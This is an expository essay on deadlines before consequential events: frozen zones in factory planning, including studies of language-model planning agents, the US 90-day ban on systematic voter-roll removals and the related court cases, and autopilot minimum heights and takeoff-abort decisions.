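According to Caetano's (2021) answer on SAP's community site, the planning run also compares each order's date with the date of the demand and issues an exception message if they differ, even when the fence caused the difference. In this example, the planner would learn that demand in week 2 is waiting for an order in week 4.

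The planner could ask the customer to wait, or increase the week 2 batch by hand after finding motors and arranging overtime. If the motors for week 3 have already arrived, the planner could build 50 of that week's pumps early. The new customer would then get everything on time, but other customers would be 50 pumps short for one week.

Suppose each late pump costs $40 a week. Waiting then costs $4,000, overtime and rush delivery cost $3,000, and moving the batch costs $2,000 plus the cost of the rearrangement. Moving the batch is cheapest if the rearrangement costs less than $1,000. The planner can find out whether the line can handle the extra work and whether the customer minds waiting, but the software usually has no record of either.

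If the planner misses the message, the default is a two-week delay. By the following Monday, week 4 has entered the frozen zone and the order for 50 pumps is fixed too. If the customer then cancels, the software can't remove the order, and the factory will build the pumps anyway unless the planner steps in.

### What a longer frozen zone costs

Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987), in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, simulated a factory's schedule for finished products but not for their components. Demand varied from period to period but was known in advance. They varied the length of the plan, how much of it they froze, and the method of freezing. They found that freezing up to half the plan had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs, and that freezing a set number of orders was better than freezing a set number of weeks.

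By that standard, freezing three of the pump factory's ten weeks would cost almost nothing. But the 1987 simulation left out surprises such as the surge in week 2.

Zhao and Lee (1993) added them. They simulated a company with two products, each with its own components at several levels, and treated every shortage as a lost sale. They ran the model with known demand and again with forecasts that could be wrong. Freezing a larger share of the plan had these effects:

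| Measure | Demand known in advance | Forecasts can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Falls | Often rises |
| Changes to the schedule | Fewer | Fewer |
| Service to customers | No effect | Often worse |

When demand was known, freezing the entire plan worked best. There was no new information about the coming weeks, so the software's revisions were mostly reshuffles made as the plan extended to later weeks. When forecasts could be wrong, some revisions were needed corrections, and freezing blocked those too. Freezing every week then gave the steadiest schedule but the worst service, while freezing a quarter of the weeks gave the best service.

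Neither study found a single percentage of the plan beyond which freezing it makes costs rise sharply. Freezing half the plan added almost no cost when demand was certain, but when demand was uncertain, freezing even a smaller share could lead to lost sales.

Safety stock, or extra inventory, is the obvious alternative to a freeze. Sridharan and Laforge (1990) compared the two for a single product with uncertain demand. Freezing part of the schedule kept it steadier and lowered the costs of setting up and storing batches, but caused more shortages for customers. Safety stock did not reliably steady the schedule and sometimes made it less stable. Kadipasaoglu and Sridharan (1995), in *Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty*, ran a similar comparison for products with several levels of components. Freezing gave the most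 stable schedules and the lowest costs. This is compatible with Zhao and Lee's result, because a moderate freeze can beat the alternatives even if a longer one would be worse.

Lin and colleagues used a cost model to study what should determine the length of the frozen zone. The model picked the same best settings as simulations in 15 of 16 environments, and in the other its choice cost only 0.2% more. They then compared eight environments, with simple or complex products, low or high costs of changing the plan, and small or large forecast errors. They found that when changes are expensive, the frozen zone must be at least as long as the total time needed to buy the materials and build the product (12 periods for the simple product and 21 for the complex one). When changes are cheap, it should be as short as possible.

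The size of the forecast errors made almost no difference to the best freeze length, which Lin and colleagues note may surprise managers. Larger errors require more safety stock, which favours a shorter freeze, but they also lead to larger changes in the plan, which favours a longer one. In this model the two effects roughly cancelled out. The result appears to contradict Zhao and Lee, but their reversal came from comparing no errors with some, whereas Lin and colleagues compared small errors with large ones. Lin and colleagues' model also always added enough safety stock to keep service at 90%, so a bad freeze raised costs instead of reducing sales.

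Similarly, the cutoff in the catering example depended more on how long repairs took than on how often the agent erred. Large forecast errors did make a badly chosen frozen zone more expensive, so a factory with poor forecasts has more to gain from choosing the right length.

The two studies also differ on how often to replan. Zhao and Lee found that replanning less often lowered costs, made the schedule more stable and improved service, whether or not demand was certain. In Lin and colleagues' model, frequent replanning was costly mainly when the frozen zone was short compared with the total lead time. With a long frozen zone, frequent replanning did little harm and could save money when changes were very expensive, because the revisions affected only distant weeks.

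### Busy factories and steadier plans

More recent work suggests that spare capacity matters too. Schlenkrich and colleagues simulated factories whose customers revised their orders every week. The software replanned weekly and could change everything except the current week's plan. But each time it planned, it had to choose quantities for the first few weeks that would suit 30 demand scenarios, as if it could not revise them later. The researchers varied the number of weeks treated this way and recorded which number cost least, with safety stock allowed.

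| Planned load on the machines | Best number of fixed weeks, two products | Best number of fixed weeks, eight products |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Not tested | 1 |
| 85% | 1 | 7 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 4 | Not tested |
| 98% | 12 | Not tested |

A factory with spare capacity can absorb a change of plan, while in a busy one each change disrupts the products that share the same machines. A third factory made only one finished product, and one week was best there at every load. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because with eight products at 85% load, fixing seven weeks was only about 0.2% cheaper than fixing all twelve. The evidence about frozen zones is also indirect, because the software could still change the plan the following week.

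Weijers and colleagues used a similar method on NXP's data to make plans more stable without freezing any part of them. Their software planned for five demand scenarios at once instead of a single forecast. In ten 26-week simulations, its plans changed less than those of the conventional software, with about the same share of deliveries on time and slightly less stock. They also cite a 2019 study of chip factories in which frozen zones made plans more stable but reduced expected profit. If planning for several scenarios works as well in practice, a factory could perhaps use a shorter frozen zone.

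Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations with assumed costs and only a few products. Lin and colleagues warned that their results might not hold where capacity is limited and called for better ways to measure what a late change costs a real factory.

### AI planning agents

Language models have begun to operate planning software, but there is only a little evidence on whether they leave the frozen zone unchanged. The most direct evidence comes from Grumbach and Görlitz (2026), in *APEX*. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turns a planner's requests into settings, and a conventional optimiser builds the schedule and checks that it keeps every fixed decision. In one test, the agent had to freeze the machine and start time of every operation due to begin in the first 30 minutes of an 80-minute plan, then reschedule the rest. It succeeded in all three attempts, and the new plan took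 no longer than the old one.

The test was easy because the simulated factory had six jobs and four machines, the request was precise, and nothing conflicted with the freeze. Grumbach and Görlitz left conflicting requests out of the study, so it doesn't show what the agent would do about a rush order in week 2.

The system allows finer rules than a single time fence. Each machine can have its own cutoff, so a factory might freeze a paint line's schedule for a week and an assembly bench's for a day. A freeze can also fix an operation's machine while leaving its start time open.

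In APEX, the agent also sets the freeze, so a company has to decide whether the agent may lift it. Grumbach and Görlitz say companies must define what an agent may do alone and who can change that authority. They propose that an authorised planner release each new plan to the factory, but they have not yet built that step.

Other systems put the human check elsewhere. In *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), the planner may get an alert from the language model that a shipment will be late, and can then have it rerun the planning tool. The new plan may involve rush shipments or moving stock between sites, the kinds of disruption a frozen zone limits. *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) describes a retailer's restocking agent, which refines its plans through continuous feedback. Analysis time fell by about 40% and the rate at which stock met demand rose by 2 to 3%,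 but neither figure measures how often suppliers had to cope with late changes.

In *Factory-simulator* (2026), one language-model agent planned production, another bought materials, and a third reviewed their decisions and could demand up to two extra revisions per period. The agents completed all 159 simulated periods with only six extra revisions. One run ended with a profit but negative cash, because customers still owed the factory money. A reviewing agent may catch bad decisions, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a late change.

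Agents make replanning much quicker. The typical session in the APEX workflow tests took about 45 seconds, so a factory could revise its plan many times a day, but its suppliers would still need two weeks to deliver a motor. Zhao and Lee's results suggest that the extra replanning would raise costs and make service worse unless the frozen zone is long enough to protect suppliers.

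## The 90-day limit on automated voter removals in the United States

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires American states to finish any programme that systematically removes ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election. The event is the election, the risky action is removing names in bulk, and the default is that a name stays on the roll. Because Congress set the cutoff by law, states can't change it the way a manufacturer can change the length of its frozen zone.

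Most of these programmes match databases and don't use machine learning. Software compares the voter roll with another list, such as driver's licence records, and flags anyone who seems to have died, moved away or never been a citizen. Some matches are wrong because two people share a name or because the second list is out of date.

KERA News' *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (2026) reports that the rule covers 44 states and Washington, D.C., and that Congress wanted to leave enough time to fix errors before the vote. During the 90 days, states may still remove people who have died or asked to come off the roll, and in many places people who have lost the right to vote through a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. They may also remove other people after reviewing each case individually. This works like escalation, since officials can still make decisions that the software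 no longer may.

The ban on systematic removals can last much longer than 90 days because it also applies before primaries. According to guidance from the Department of Justice, a state whose federal primary falls less than 90 days before the general election must finish any systematic removals 90 days before the primary and carry out no more until after the general election. A state with a primary on 18 August 2026 would have had to stop by 20 May, more than five months before the general election on 3 November. *Voter Registration List Maintenance*, a differently worded version of the department's guidance, applies this requirement only to programmes based on changes of address.

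### One wrong match

Suppose a woman gets her driver's licence as a permanent resident, becomes a citizen four years later and registers to vote. Nobody updates the licence record, so she appears to be a non-citizen when the state compares its lists. The county deactivates her registration immediately and writes to tell her. The table uses an illustrative figure of 35 days for correcting the error.

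| Step | Days taken | If the match comes 90 days before the election | If it comes 10 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The county prints and posts the letter | 5 | 85 days left | 5 days left |
| The letter arrives and she opens it | 6 | 79 days left | 1 day after the election |
| She finds her naturalisation certificate and sends a copy | 14 | 65 days left | 15 days after |
| The county checks the copy and restores her registration | 10 | 55 days left | 25 days after |

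With 90 days left, she is back on the roll almost two months before the election. If only ten days are left, the county finishes just the first step in time, and she probably learns of the problem at the polling station.

Some of these steps can take much longer. Hillygus, Morris and Pearson point out in *Brief of Amici Curiae Social Scientists* that naturalisation documents can be difficult to replace, so a voter who has lost her certificate might miss the election even with 90 days' notice. If the letter goes to an old address, she may not find out until she tries to vote. She may also be unable to register again, because federal law lets states close registration up to 30 days before an election. She can cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count only if they later confirm that she is eligible. This gives her some time after the election, but she still has to produce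 her proof quickly.

Some states write to voters before cancelling their registrations. LeBombard (2026), in a court declaration for the League of Women Voters, describes Texas counties giving people 30 days to prove their citizenship. This prevents a wrongful cancellation if the voter sees the letter and has the documents. The waiting period also delays the cancellation, so an unanswered letter sent 40 days before an election leads to a cancellation ten days before it.

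### *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State*

The leading case on the rule began in Florida in 2012. The state compared its voter roll with driver's licence records, got a list of 180,000 possible non-citizens, and sent 2,625 of the names to county officials, according to Midpage's *Arcia v. Detzner*. The state suspended the programme at the end of April. Karla Arcia and Melande Antoine, both naturalised citizens, were among the people the programme had wrongly flagged.

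Florida then obtained access to SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status. According to the Eleventh Circuit (2014), the secretary of state planned to send counties the names of registered voters whom SAVE identified as non-citizens, although fewer than 90 days remained before the general election. Arcia, Antoine and three organisations sued and at first lost. The Federal Judicial Center records that two district judges in Florida held that the 90-day rule did not cover non-citizens.

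The appeals court disagreed, and Judge Beverly Martin (2014) ruled in *Karla Vanessa Arcia, et al v. Florida Secretary of State* that Florida had broken the law. Her main reason, quoted by Project Vote (2014), was that eligible voters removed days or weeks before an election will probably be unable to correct the mistake in time to vote. Congress therefore allowed systematic removals at any time except the 90 days before an election, when "the risk of disfranchising eligible voters is the greatest".

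This reasoning applies even when the matching is more accurate. The federal SAVE data were more reliable than Florida's licence records and should have produced fewer errors, but a voter whom SAVE wrongly flagged would have needed just as long to fix the problem.

Martin called the programme systematic because it relied on a "mass computerized data-matching process" (quoted in FindLaw's *Statute Says*). She closed by saying that a state may still investigate possible non-citizens within the 90 days and remove them "on the basis of individualized information" (reproduced on the Election Law Blog).

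The court ruled well over a year after the election. It decided the case anyway because 90 days is too short to finish a lawsuit and Florida could have run the same programme again. An appeal can therefore clarify the cutoff for later elections, but voters a state has just removed depend on emergency orders.

### Alabama and Virginia in 2024

Alabama's secretary of state, Wes Allen, announced a programme to remove voters on 13 August 2024, 84 days before the general election. It flagged 3,251 people because the Department of Homeland Security had once issued them non-citizen identification numbers, according to From the Trenches World Report's *DoJ Sues Alabama For Voter Roll Purge Program Targeting Noncitizens*. Allen acknowledged that some might have become citizens since, and said the federal government had not given him up-to-date lists. He told counties to deactivate all of them, and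 anyone who was eligible had to submit a new form to stay registered. The Justice Department found that even some native-born citizens had received letters.

More than 2,000 of these people, or over 60%, turned out to be eligible. Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Alabama's Election Eve Voter Purge* (2024) reports that Judge Anna Manasco ordered Alabama in October to pause the programme until after the election and to restore the wrongly deactivated voters within three days. Allen had also referred everyone on the list to the state's attorney general for criminal investigation. The law requires a state to complete its programme by the 90th day before an election, but Alabama only began its own six days after that deadline.

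In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin signed an order on 7 August, the first day of the frozen period, that called for daily updates to the roll. According to the ABA Journal, the order sped up the removal of people who had ticked a box on a driver's licence application indicating that they weren't citizens. A ticked box is better evidence than an old identification number because it comes from the voter, but a citizen can tick the wrong one. The state removed more than 1,600 people, some of whom were eligible, but there is no count of eligible people removed comparable to Alabama's.

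Judge Patricia Giles ordered Virginia to restore the removed voters to the rolls, and on 27 October the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals declined to suspend her order. Blue Virginia (2024) quotes the appeals judges, who thought the state's claim of irreparable harm was weak because Virginia could still cancel registrations one at a time and prosecute any non-citizen who voted. Three days later the Supreme Court suspended Giles's order without giving a reason, and the removals stood for the election on 5 November.

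No court reached a final decision on the Virginia programme. Sneed (2026), in *Trump and GOP push for aggressive voter roll purges*, reports that a new governor, Abigail Spanberger, ended it in 2026 and that the parties settled. The unexplained order encouraged officials elsewhere to test the rule again.

### Checking whole voter rolls with SAVE

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) began about 40 years ago as a way to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states search it in bulk, according to WVIA's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Texas ran all 18 million of its voters through the new version. The administration says the system can handle more than a million requests a day, the Los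 Angeles Times reports in *Supreme Court upholds Trump's expanded data checks to spot noncitizens* (2026).

The government has not published an overall error rate. KSL's *Supreme Court restores Trump's mass voter verification system* cites an election official in Travis County, Texas, who said that 25% of the people SAVE flagged there as non-citizens had already proved they were citizens. That is a minimum, since others on the list may be citizens who haven't yet shown proof. News reports put the error rate in St. Louis County at 81% or more. Journalists at the Texas Tribune and ProPublica found at least 87 people across Texas whom the system had wrongly flagged, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder*. Brian Broderick, who heads the division that runs SAVE, told the journalists that it can't always find the most current citizenship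 information. An outdated federal record can therefore cause a naturalised citizen to be wrongly flagged, just as an old licence can.

Even a check that makes very few errors overall can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose one in 10,000 of Texas's 18 million registered voters is a non-citizen, and SAVE flags all of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 citizens. SAVE would classify 99.99% of voters correctly, but it would flag about 1,800 citizens along with 1,800 non-citizens, so half of the letters would go to citizens.

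In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the expanded system. She found that states were "actively removing United States citizens from voter rolls", as quoted in NTD's *Judge Blocks Trump Admin From Using Immigration Database for Voter Roll Verification*. On 25 September the Supreme Court, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), lifted the block while the appeal continues. The majority said Sooknanan's order stopped the federal government from helping states with individual inquiries, which the law allows even in the last 90 days. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with two colleagues, wrote that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalised citizens.

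The ruling came 39 days before the election. If a Texas county had written to a voter that day, her 30 days to reply would have ended nine days before the vote. SAVE makes it much faster to find names, but voters still need as long to receive a letter and find a lost certificate.

### Disputes around the 2026 elections

In October 2026 the Justice Department told California that it had found more than 20,000 likely non-citizens among the state's 23 million registered voters. It wanted officials to set aside these voters' ballots until officials could confirm their citizenship. Data scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gained access to the list through a court order and found that 42% of the names weren't on the current roll, according to KJZZ's *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots* (2026). They also found naturalised citizens on the list.

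A district judge refused the request, and so did a divided appeals court, which cited the 90-day rule among its reasons. On 2 November, the day before the election, the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

In principle, setting a ballot aside is less drastic than removing a name from the rolls, because officials can count it later, like a provisional ballot, if the voter turns out to be a citizen. But CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to force California to separate mail ballots* (2026) reports that voters had already returned more than six million mail ballots. Counties would have had to create a sorting system during the count, and a mistake in it would have been hard to find in time. Washington's secretary of state received a similar demand concerning more than 400 people and said many of them were citizens.

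### Whether the rule covers non-citizens

The Supreme Court is due to hear arguments on 8 December 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota*, which could settle whether the 90-day rule applies to non-citizens. The case concerns a 2022 Arizona law that requires officials to keep checking the voter roll against databases during the last 90 days before an election. They must remove anyone they identify as a non-citizen who doesn't send proof of citizenship within 35 days of a notice. The Ninth Circuit held in February 2025 that federal law overrides this programme. A Supreme Court decision is unlikely before 2027.

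The Justice Department sued Alabama and Virginia in 2024, but under the Trump administration it supports the Republican side. Mooppan, Sell and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the United States as Respondent in Support of Petitioner*, base their argument on a neighbouring provision. It forbids states to remove a "registrant" at any time except on request or because of death, a criminal conviction, mental incapacity or a change of residence. Non-citizenship isn't on the list, so a literal reading would stop states from ever removing a non-citizen. Mooppan and colleagues call this result absurd and conclude that a "registrant" must be somebody who registered properly. They also conclude that the "ineligible voters" in the 90-day rule are registrants who later lost their eligibility, so neither term would cover non-citizens.

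The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also argues that critics have misread the rule and points out that the passage just before it covers only people who have moved.

According to RedState's *Supreme Court to Take Up Major Election Integrity Case* (2026), the Democratic National Committee and the Arizona Democratic Party reply that the rule governs how and when states carry out large-scale removals, rather than who is eligible to vote. The wording gives them some support, since the rule applies to "any program" of systematic removal and its exceptions include the dead but not non-citizens.

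The literal reading of the neighbouring provision is a problem for the challengers, since even *Arcia* accepted that states may remove non-citizens. The states' reading is difficult in practice because software can apply an exemption for non-citizens only if it can identify them, and it makes mistakes in doing so. In Alabama, the exemption would have covered a list of mostly eligible voters.

The states' concern also has some basis. Mooppan and colleagues say that non-citizens may try to register during the last 90 days, and that New Jersey recently admitted having thousands of non-citizens on its roll, hundreds of whom had voted. Zach Parkinson, a spokesman for the Republican National Committee, told Sneed it was absurd for a "technicality" to stop officials from keeping accurate rolls.

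Alabama's figures allow a rough comparison of the two harms. Suppose 60% of the 2,000 eligible people on its list, or 1,200, would have voted. Suppose also that the other 1,251 were all non-citizens and that one in ten of them, or about 125, would have voted, roughly the proportion in New Jersey. If an illegal vote does as much harm as a lost lawful one, removing the whole list does more harm than good when more than about 10% of the wrongly removed voters can't get back on the roll in time. If getting back on takes 35 days on average, with the same exponential pattern as in the catering example, removals within about 79 days of the election cross that threshold.

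The result is close to 90 partly by luck, since most of the inputs are guesses. A more accurate list would justify a later cutoff. If only a quarter of the people on it were citizens, the same calculation would give 24 days. Removals made ten days before the election would do more harm than good even with that list, because about 75% of the errors would still be unrepaired on election day.

A cutoff fixed by law can't adjust to the quality of each list. Hillygus and colleagues defend it as a clear rule that spares voters needless burdens and confusion and is consistent with many other election deadlines. It also means that a judge doesn't have to estimate an error rate during a campaign, when the state holds most of the data and may not know the error rate itself.

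### When software chooses the names

Even if the rule covers non-citizens, states can still remove them individually, so what counts as an individual removal matters a great deal. The Justice Department's guidance describes a general programme as one "without any individualized analysis or investigation". Cancelling a registration automatically after a computer match is clearly systematic, while an official who receives a complaint about one voter, looks up her records and speaks to her is clearly conducting an individual review. It is harder to classify a review in which an official receives thousands of names from a computer and goes through them one at a time.

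The Trump administration has argued that a state's removals can count as individual if the federal government has done the screening. Rivas (2026) reports in *In SAVE ruling, Supreme Court signals path to weaken key protection* that the Justice Department, in a lawsuit over Georgia's voter file, said the rule would not then stop the state from acting on particular names. In August 2026 Homeland Security officials told Nevada that they had "kind of already completed the systematic part". Rivas writes for Democracy Docket, whose founder's law firm represents the challengers in the Arizona case. The Supreme Court left the question open in September because neither side had asked for an answer.

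The text gives the argument some support, because the rule limits what states do and doesn't mention federal agencies. But the argument would allow two permitted steps to produce a forbidden result, as can happen with a coding agent's permissions. A voter removed from the rolls in October has the same problem whether a state or a federal computer selected her name.

A more useful test of individual review is whether the official looks for evidence the match lacked, such as a recent naturalisation record or proof of citizenship already in the county's files. An official who only confirms that SAVE has flagged the voter adds nothing to the match. In Travis County, checking the county's files would have cleared at least a quarter of the matches before anyone had to send a letter.

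Workload roughly indicates whether such reviews are happening. At two minutes a name, reviewing a list of 20,000 takes about 670 hours. At half an hour a name, it takes 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time employee. A state that finishes such a list in a week without a very large staff is probably just approving the software's choices. It could show otherwise by publishing how often its reviewers overrule a match. If a quarter of the matches are wrong and reviewers overrule only 1% of all matches, most of the errors are getting through.

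How the county treats voters who don't reply matters just as much. A voter who doesn't answer a request for proof of citizenship may be a non-citizen, but she may also be away from home or never have received the letter. If the county cancels her registration when the 30 days run out, it has in effect removed her on the basis of the match alone. For the review to be individual, the county would have to keep her on the roll until an official found further evidence that she isn't a citizen.

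## Aircraft: minimum heights for autopilot use and the decision to abandon a takeoff

The voter-roll cutoff falls 90 days before an election because letters and paperwork are slow. A pilot can correct an autopilot fault in a few seconds, so the cutoff for a landing airliner can fall a few seconds before touchdown. Regulators express this cutoff as a height above the runway.

The event is the landing, and the risky action is letting the autopilot steer. The flight manual sets a minimum height for autopilot use, below which the pilot must fly by hand. An aircraft with a certified automatic landing system may stay on autopilot down to the runway. Ordinary autopilots follow fixed control rules and don't use machine learning. The pilot normally switches the autopilot off at the minimum height, so the limit depends on a person following it.

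### Why the limit is a height

Airliners usually approach the runway at an angle of 3 degrees. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, they descend about 12.4 feet per second. An aircraft at 500 feet therefore has about 40 seconds before it reaches the runway, one at 200 feet has about 16, and one at 50 feet has about 4.

A countdown in seconds would be less reliable, because the time to touchdown varies with speed and wind, and a fault can change it abruptly. If the autopilot pushed the nose down as hard as in the example below, an aircraft with 16 seconds left would hit the ground in about five. Instruments can measure height directly, and the pilot needs height to recover.

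For decades, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum altitudes for use of autopilot* set two limits on how low American airlines could use the autopilot during an instrument approach, and the higher one applied. One was twice the most height the aircraft would lose in an autopilot malfunction. The other was 50 feet below the approved minimum for the approach, which is the height at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the approach and climb. If that minimum was 200 feet, the autopilot had to be off by 150 feet, even in an aircraft that would lose at most 20 feet in a malfunction.

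The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its rule on minimum heights for autopilot use in 2014. The FAA (2014) explained that technical standards for autopilots dated back to 1947 and had been revised eight times since 1959, while the rules on minimum heights had hardly changed. According to the US Department of Transportation, the new rule accounts for what modern autopilots can do and lets older ones keep their existing limits.

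A similar limit applies after takeoff, when the pilot flies by hand first and the autopilot takes over later. The FAA's *Revision to Minimum Altitudes for the Use of an Autopilot* (1997) allowed approved autopilots to take over below 500 feet.

### Testing with deliberate faults

The organiser of a catering order has to estimate repair times from whatever mistakes happen to be on record. Aircraft makers can measure them by causing faults on purpose. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) and a flight test guide from the FAA (2018) describe the procedure:

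1. Engineers choose the worst fault that their safety assessment has identified and introduce it at a safe height. In a "hardover", a control moves quickly to its limit. In a "slowover", it drifts away from the correct position.
2. The test pilot identifies the recognition point, when an ordinary airline pilot flying in cloud would realise that something was wrong. For a hardover, this is normally at least one second after the fault begins. Seeing the control column move doesn't count as recognition.
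3. The test pilot waits for a prescribed delay, which represents the time an airline pilot would take to react.
4. The test pilot recovers with a gentle pull-up that adds no more than about 0.5 g, or half the acceleration of gravity.
5. Engineers measure how far the wheels sank below their normal path.

The delay depends on how closely the crew is likely to be watching:

| Phase of flight | Delay between recognition and recovery |
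|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Turns and other manoeuvres | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Last part of the landing, below about 80 feet | None |

The three-second figure is old, and guidance from the FAA (1968) already included it.

The next step is to turn the measured loss into a minimum height. On an approach without vertical guidance from the ground or a navigation system, an autopilot with no protection against its own faults typically gets this limit:

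minimum use height = the greater of 50 feet and 2 × the height lost.

When the aircraft is following a guided glide path, engineers use a geometric method instead. They draw a line that passes 15 feet above the start of the runway and rises one foot for every 29 feet back along the approach. This line is shallower than the aircraft's path, which rises about one foot in 19, and it leaves an acceptable margin above obstacles. They slide the measured path of the wheels down the glide path until it just touches the line or the runway. The minimum height is the height on the normal path at which the pilot would have to take over to stay clear. EASA (2006), the European regulator, proposed the same method, with the same one-second delay and line.

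### A worked example

Suppose a fault makes an aircraft accelerate downwards from its normal path at 0.3 g, or 9.7 feet per second every second. The pilot recognises the fault after one second, waits another second and pulls up at 0.5 g.

| Time since the fault began | Stage | Distance below the normal path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Pilot recognises the fault | 5 feet |
| 2 seconds | Pilot begins to recover | 19 feet |
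| 3.2 seconds | Aircraft stops sinking away from the path | 31 feet |

The height lost is 31 feet. The minimum use height is twice that, 62 feet, because that is more than 50. At the normal rate of descent, the aircraft reaches this cutoff five seconds before landing.

Taking over at 62 feet is early enough because the pilot does so whether or not anything has gone wrong. If the autopilot stayed on, a fault began at 62 feet and the pilot took 3.2 seconds to correct it, the aircraft would hit the ground, because it would also descend 40 feet along its normal path in that time. With the takeover at 62 feet, the worst case is a fault that begins two seconds earlier, at about 87 feet. The pilot then starts to recover just as the aircraft should be passing 62 feet, and the aircraft returns to a normal rate of descent with about 16 feet to spare. A later fault has less time to act before the pilot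 takes over, so it does less harm. The FAA gives this reason for basing the minimum height on the point where recovery starts.

For a steady fault like this one, a short formula gives the height lost:

height lost = ½ × a × T² × (1 + a/r),

where a is the acceleration caused by the fault, r is the acceleration of the recovery, and T is the time before the pilot acts. Because T is squared, a slow response is very expensive. If the pilot took four seconds instead of two, the aircraft would lose 124 feet, and the minimum height would rise to 247 feet. In the catering example, doubling the repair time only doubled the cutoff.

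Designers can also reduce the effect of a fault by limiting how far the autopilot may move the controls. If that halved the acceleration to 0.15 g, the height loss would fall to about 13 feet, and the 50-foot floor would then set the limit.

### Where the test may be too optimistic

The one-second delay assumes that the pilot is watching carefully. If a pilot took three seconds to react to the fault in the example, the aircraft would be 77 feet below its path when the recovery began, so a 62-foot minimum would be too low. Test pilots also know that a fault is coming, so they must estimate when another pilot would notice it.

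Even experts can be slow to recognise what is going wrong. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the crash of an Airbus A330 during a test flight at Toulouse in 1994. The crew were testing how the autopilot handled an engine failure. They switched it on six seconds after takeoff and reduced one engine to idle two seconds later. The autopilot had calculated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute with both engines running, but the aircraft could now manage only 2,000. The autopilot kept raising the nose to follow the calculated climb. The pilots saw that something was wrong but couldn't work out what the autopilot was doing or why. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was more than 31 degrees up and it was too late to recover.

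Taking over can also be dangerous if the autopilot has been compensating for a problem the pilots haven't noticed. In 1985 an engine failed on a Boeing 747 at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot held the aircraft roughly straight by lowering one wing while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain finally disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived to 9,500 feet before he regained control. On an approach, there would have been no room to recover. The FAA therefore tells engineers to consider how hard the aircraft will be to handle when the pilot takes over, particularly in a strong crosswind.

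Slow drifts need a different test because the pilot may not feel them. On a guided approach, the FAA suggests assuming that the crew will notice a drift once their instruments show a set deviation from the glide path. This deviation is larger in gusty conditions than in smooth air because gusts also move the needle.

Despite these weaknesses, inserting faults deliberately is much more informative than waiting for real ones. The FAA's test guide calls for about 20 test approaches to approve a system for approaches down to 100 feet. Even if all of them went perfectly, a failure rate as high as 14% would still be statistically plausible. Those flights show that the autopilot steers accurately, but not that faults are rare. By inserting a fault, engineers can learn what happens when the autopilot fails without having to know how often it will.

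### How automatic landing avoids the cutoff

In thick fog, a pilot may not see the runway in time to land by hand. An autopilot cutoff at 62 feet would then leave the decision to a pilot with too little information to make it, and the aircraft would have to land elsewhere.

American regulators allowed an exception in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Automatic Pilot*, which followed a proposal of June 1965, let airlines apply to use the autopilot all the way to touchdown if they met certain criteria. An airline therefore can't claim the exception just because its autopilot usually lands well.

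The main technical requirement is redundancy. An autopilot "channel" is a set of sensors and computers that can compute steering commands on its own. With a single channel, a wrong command may go straight to the controls. With two, the system can detect a disagreement but not determine which command is right, so it disconnects and leaves the aircraft steady for the pilot to take over. Engineers call this fail-passive, and the FAA says such a system will typically have a minimum height of no less than 50 feet on an approach without vertical guidance.

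With three channels, the two that agree can outvote the third, and the landing continues. Such a system is called fail-operational. Some aircraft get the same result from two pairs of computers, where each pair shuts down if its two computers disagree. The pilot no longer has to take over because of a single fault in the last few seconds.

Suppose each channel has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during the last half-minute. A single-channel system would fail on one landing in 100,000. With three channels, the chance that at least two fail is about three in ten billion. This makes p in the break-even calculation so small that the machine should act alone right up to the event, as should a catering agent that almost never errs.

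That figure holds only if the channels fail independently. A mistake in shared software, or the loss of a shared power supply, could affect all three at once. The FAA requires manufacturers to analyse these shared causes of failure. Three copies of the same language model would be a poor substitute for three independent channels, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Deciding whether to abandon a takeoff

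On an approach, the pilot takes over from the automation as time runs out, but during a takeoff there may be a case for having the automation take over from the pilot.

Every takeoff has a decision speed, called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, runway length and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the standard rule is to stop. At V1 or above, there may be too little runway left to stop, so the pilot should continue, climb away on the remaining power and return for an emergency landing. The event here is the aircraft reaching V1, and the pilot has to decide before then.

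The rule is simple, but according to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The pilot must also check the speed, because the usual message, "Engine failure", means stop before V1 and continue after it.

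### Inagaki's model

In a series of papers from 1997 to 2000, Inagaki analysed mathematically who should make this decision. His model compares the expected loss under each arrangement once an alarm has sounded. It makes three main assumptions:

- The sensor can give a false alarm.
- The pilot may misunderstand the situation, or may hesitate because they can't tell whether the alarm is real.
- Wrong decisions and late decisions both have costs, which vary with the situation.

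From these he proved that the pilot should decide when the aircraft's speed is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

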